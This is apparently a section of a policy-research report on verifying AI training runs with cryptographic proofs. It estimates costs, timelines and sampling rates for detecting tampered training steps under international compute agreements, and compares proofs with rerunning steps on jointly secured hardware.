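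### One step, a sample and a full proof

| Milestone | Likely date | Computing cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at frontier scale, integer arithmetic | 2027–2028 | About $7,600 | Backward pass and optimizer for a full-size model |
| Sampled run, integer arithmetic | 2029–2031 | About 3% of the run for 300 steps | Training a competitive model in integers |
| Sampled run, floating point | 2030–2032 | 2–10% of the run, plus the proofs | Backward pass, repeatable training and network records |
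| Full proof for the price of the run, integer arithmetic | 2031–2035 | 100% of the run | Cheaper commitments and lookups |

Proving a single training step mostly requires engineering. FlashProve already proves the forward pass of a 400-billion-parameter model, and VeriLoRA proves a restricted backward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Someone still has to prove the gradients of all the weights and the optimizer's update, and then join about 650 batches into one proof.

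The GPU time would cost far less than the developers' salaries. Anthropic lists eight people on its FlashProve announcement. Employing a team of that size for a year at $400,000 per person would cost $3.2 million, which an AI company or a government research institute could afford.

Commercial demand may not pay for the work needed to prove training, though. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organization FAR.AI, describes proofs of which model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful, partly because they help developers detect tampering by insiders. Companies therefore have a reason to improve proofs of inference, and those improvements also help with proving the forward pass in training. There is no such market yet for proofs of the backward pass, so governments or foundations may have to fund them.

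Suppose a trainer sets aside 5 percent of a run's computing budget to prove a random sample of its steps. For the Llama run, that would cover about 510 of the estimated 975,000 steps at late-2026 overhead, which would give a 95 percent chance of catching tampering if 0.6 percent of all steps were altered. With a tenth of that overhead, which the slower trend reaches in early 2029, the same budget would give the same chance of catching tampering in 0.06 percent of steps. At an overhead of 1, it would do so with as few as 60 altered steps. Sampling becomes more useful as overhead falls, and few auditors would need a full proof.

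Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think companies would accept an overhead of less than 10 percent but not a doubling of their costs. A 5 percent overhead on a $1 billion run is $50 million. A company would probably pay that much only if a law required it or important customers asked for it.

The floating-point version will probably not be ready by mid-2029, because the project would have to solve several hard problems at once and then add support for mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning. An integer version could come sooner if a developer were willing to train with integer arithmetic, but a model that performed even slightly worse could cost the developer more than the proofs would.

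Governments would have to compare proofs with other ways to check an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes rerunning random parts of a training run on a cluster that both sides have secured. Rerunning 300 steps would take 0.03 percent of the run's computation, about one-hundredth of what proving those steps would take. Proofs are worth the extra computation only if the two sides can't agree on hardware they both trust.

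Whichever method they choose, they also have to look for undeclared data centers and undeclared use of known ones. According to the same report, a verification system is about as reliable as its weakest part. A country that could hide a large cluster would have little reason to tamper with a declared run, so spending more on proofs would then add little protection.

The alternative to verification could also be very expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the technical tools for verification aren't ready. David, who isn't an expert in the field, expects better tools to make a treaty less costly and more likely. Under such a treaty, even an overhead of 1, where verification uses as much computing power as training, could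 be acceptable, since half of the computing power could still go into training.

A full proof, covering every training step, makes sense mainly when a few altered steps could do serious harm. A company is unlikely to double its training budget for this, but a government might do so for a model it intended to use in weapons or critical infrastructure.

The proof can be produced after training ends. A trainer could use integer arithmetic, commit to the data and the weights during the run, and save enough states to rerun every step. Waiting four years would reduce the cost of fully proving the Llama run from $7.4 billion to about $110 million on the slower trend, before any savings from faster GPUs. A trainer who expected such a proof would have a reason not to cheat.

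A proof that arrives four years late can support a lawsuit or a penalty, but it can't stop people from using a dangerous model in the meantime. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also predicts that violations will become easier as chips and algorithms improve, so nobody could enforce a fixed compute limit forever. A government that needs to know about a new model before its release would have to rely on samples of the run, or pay much more to prove the whole run at once.
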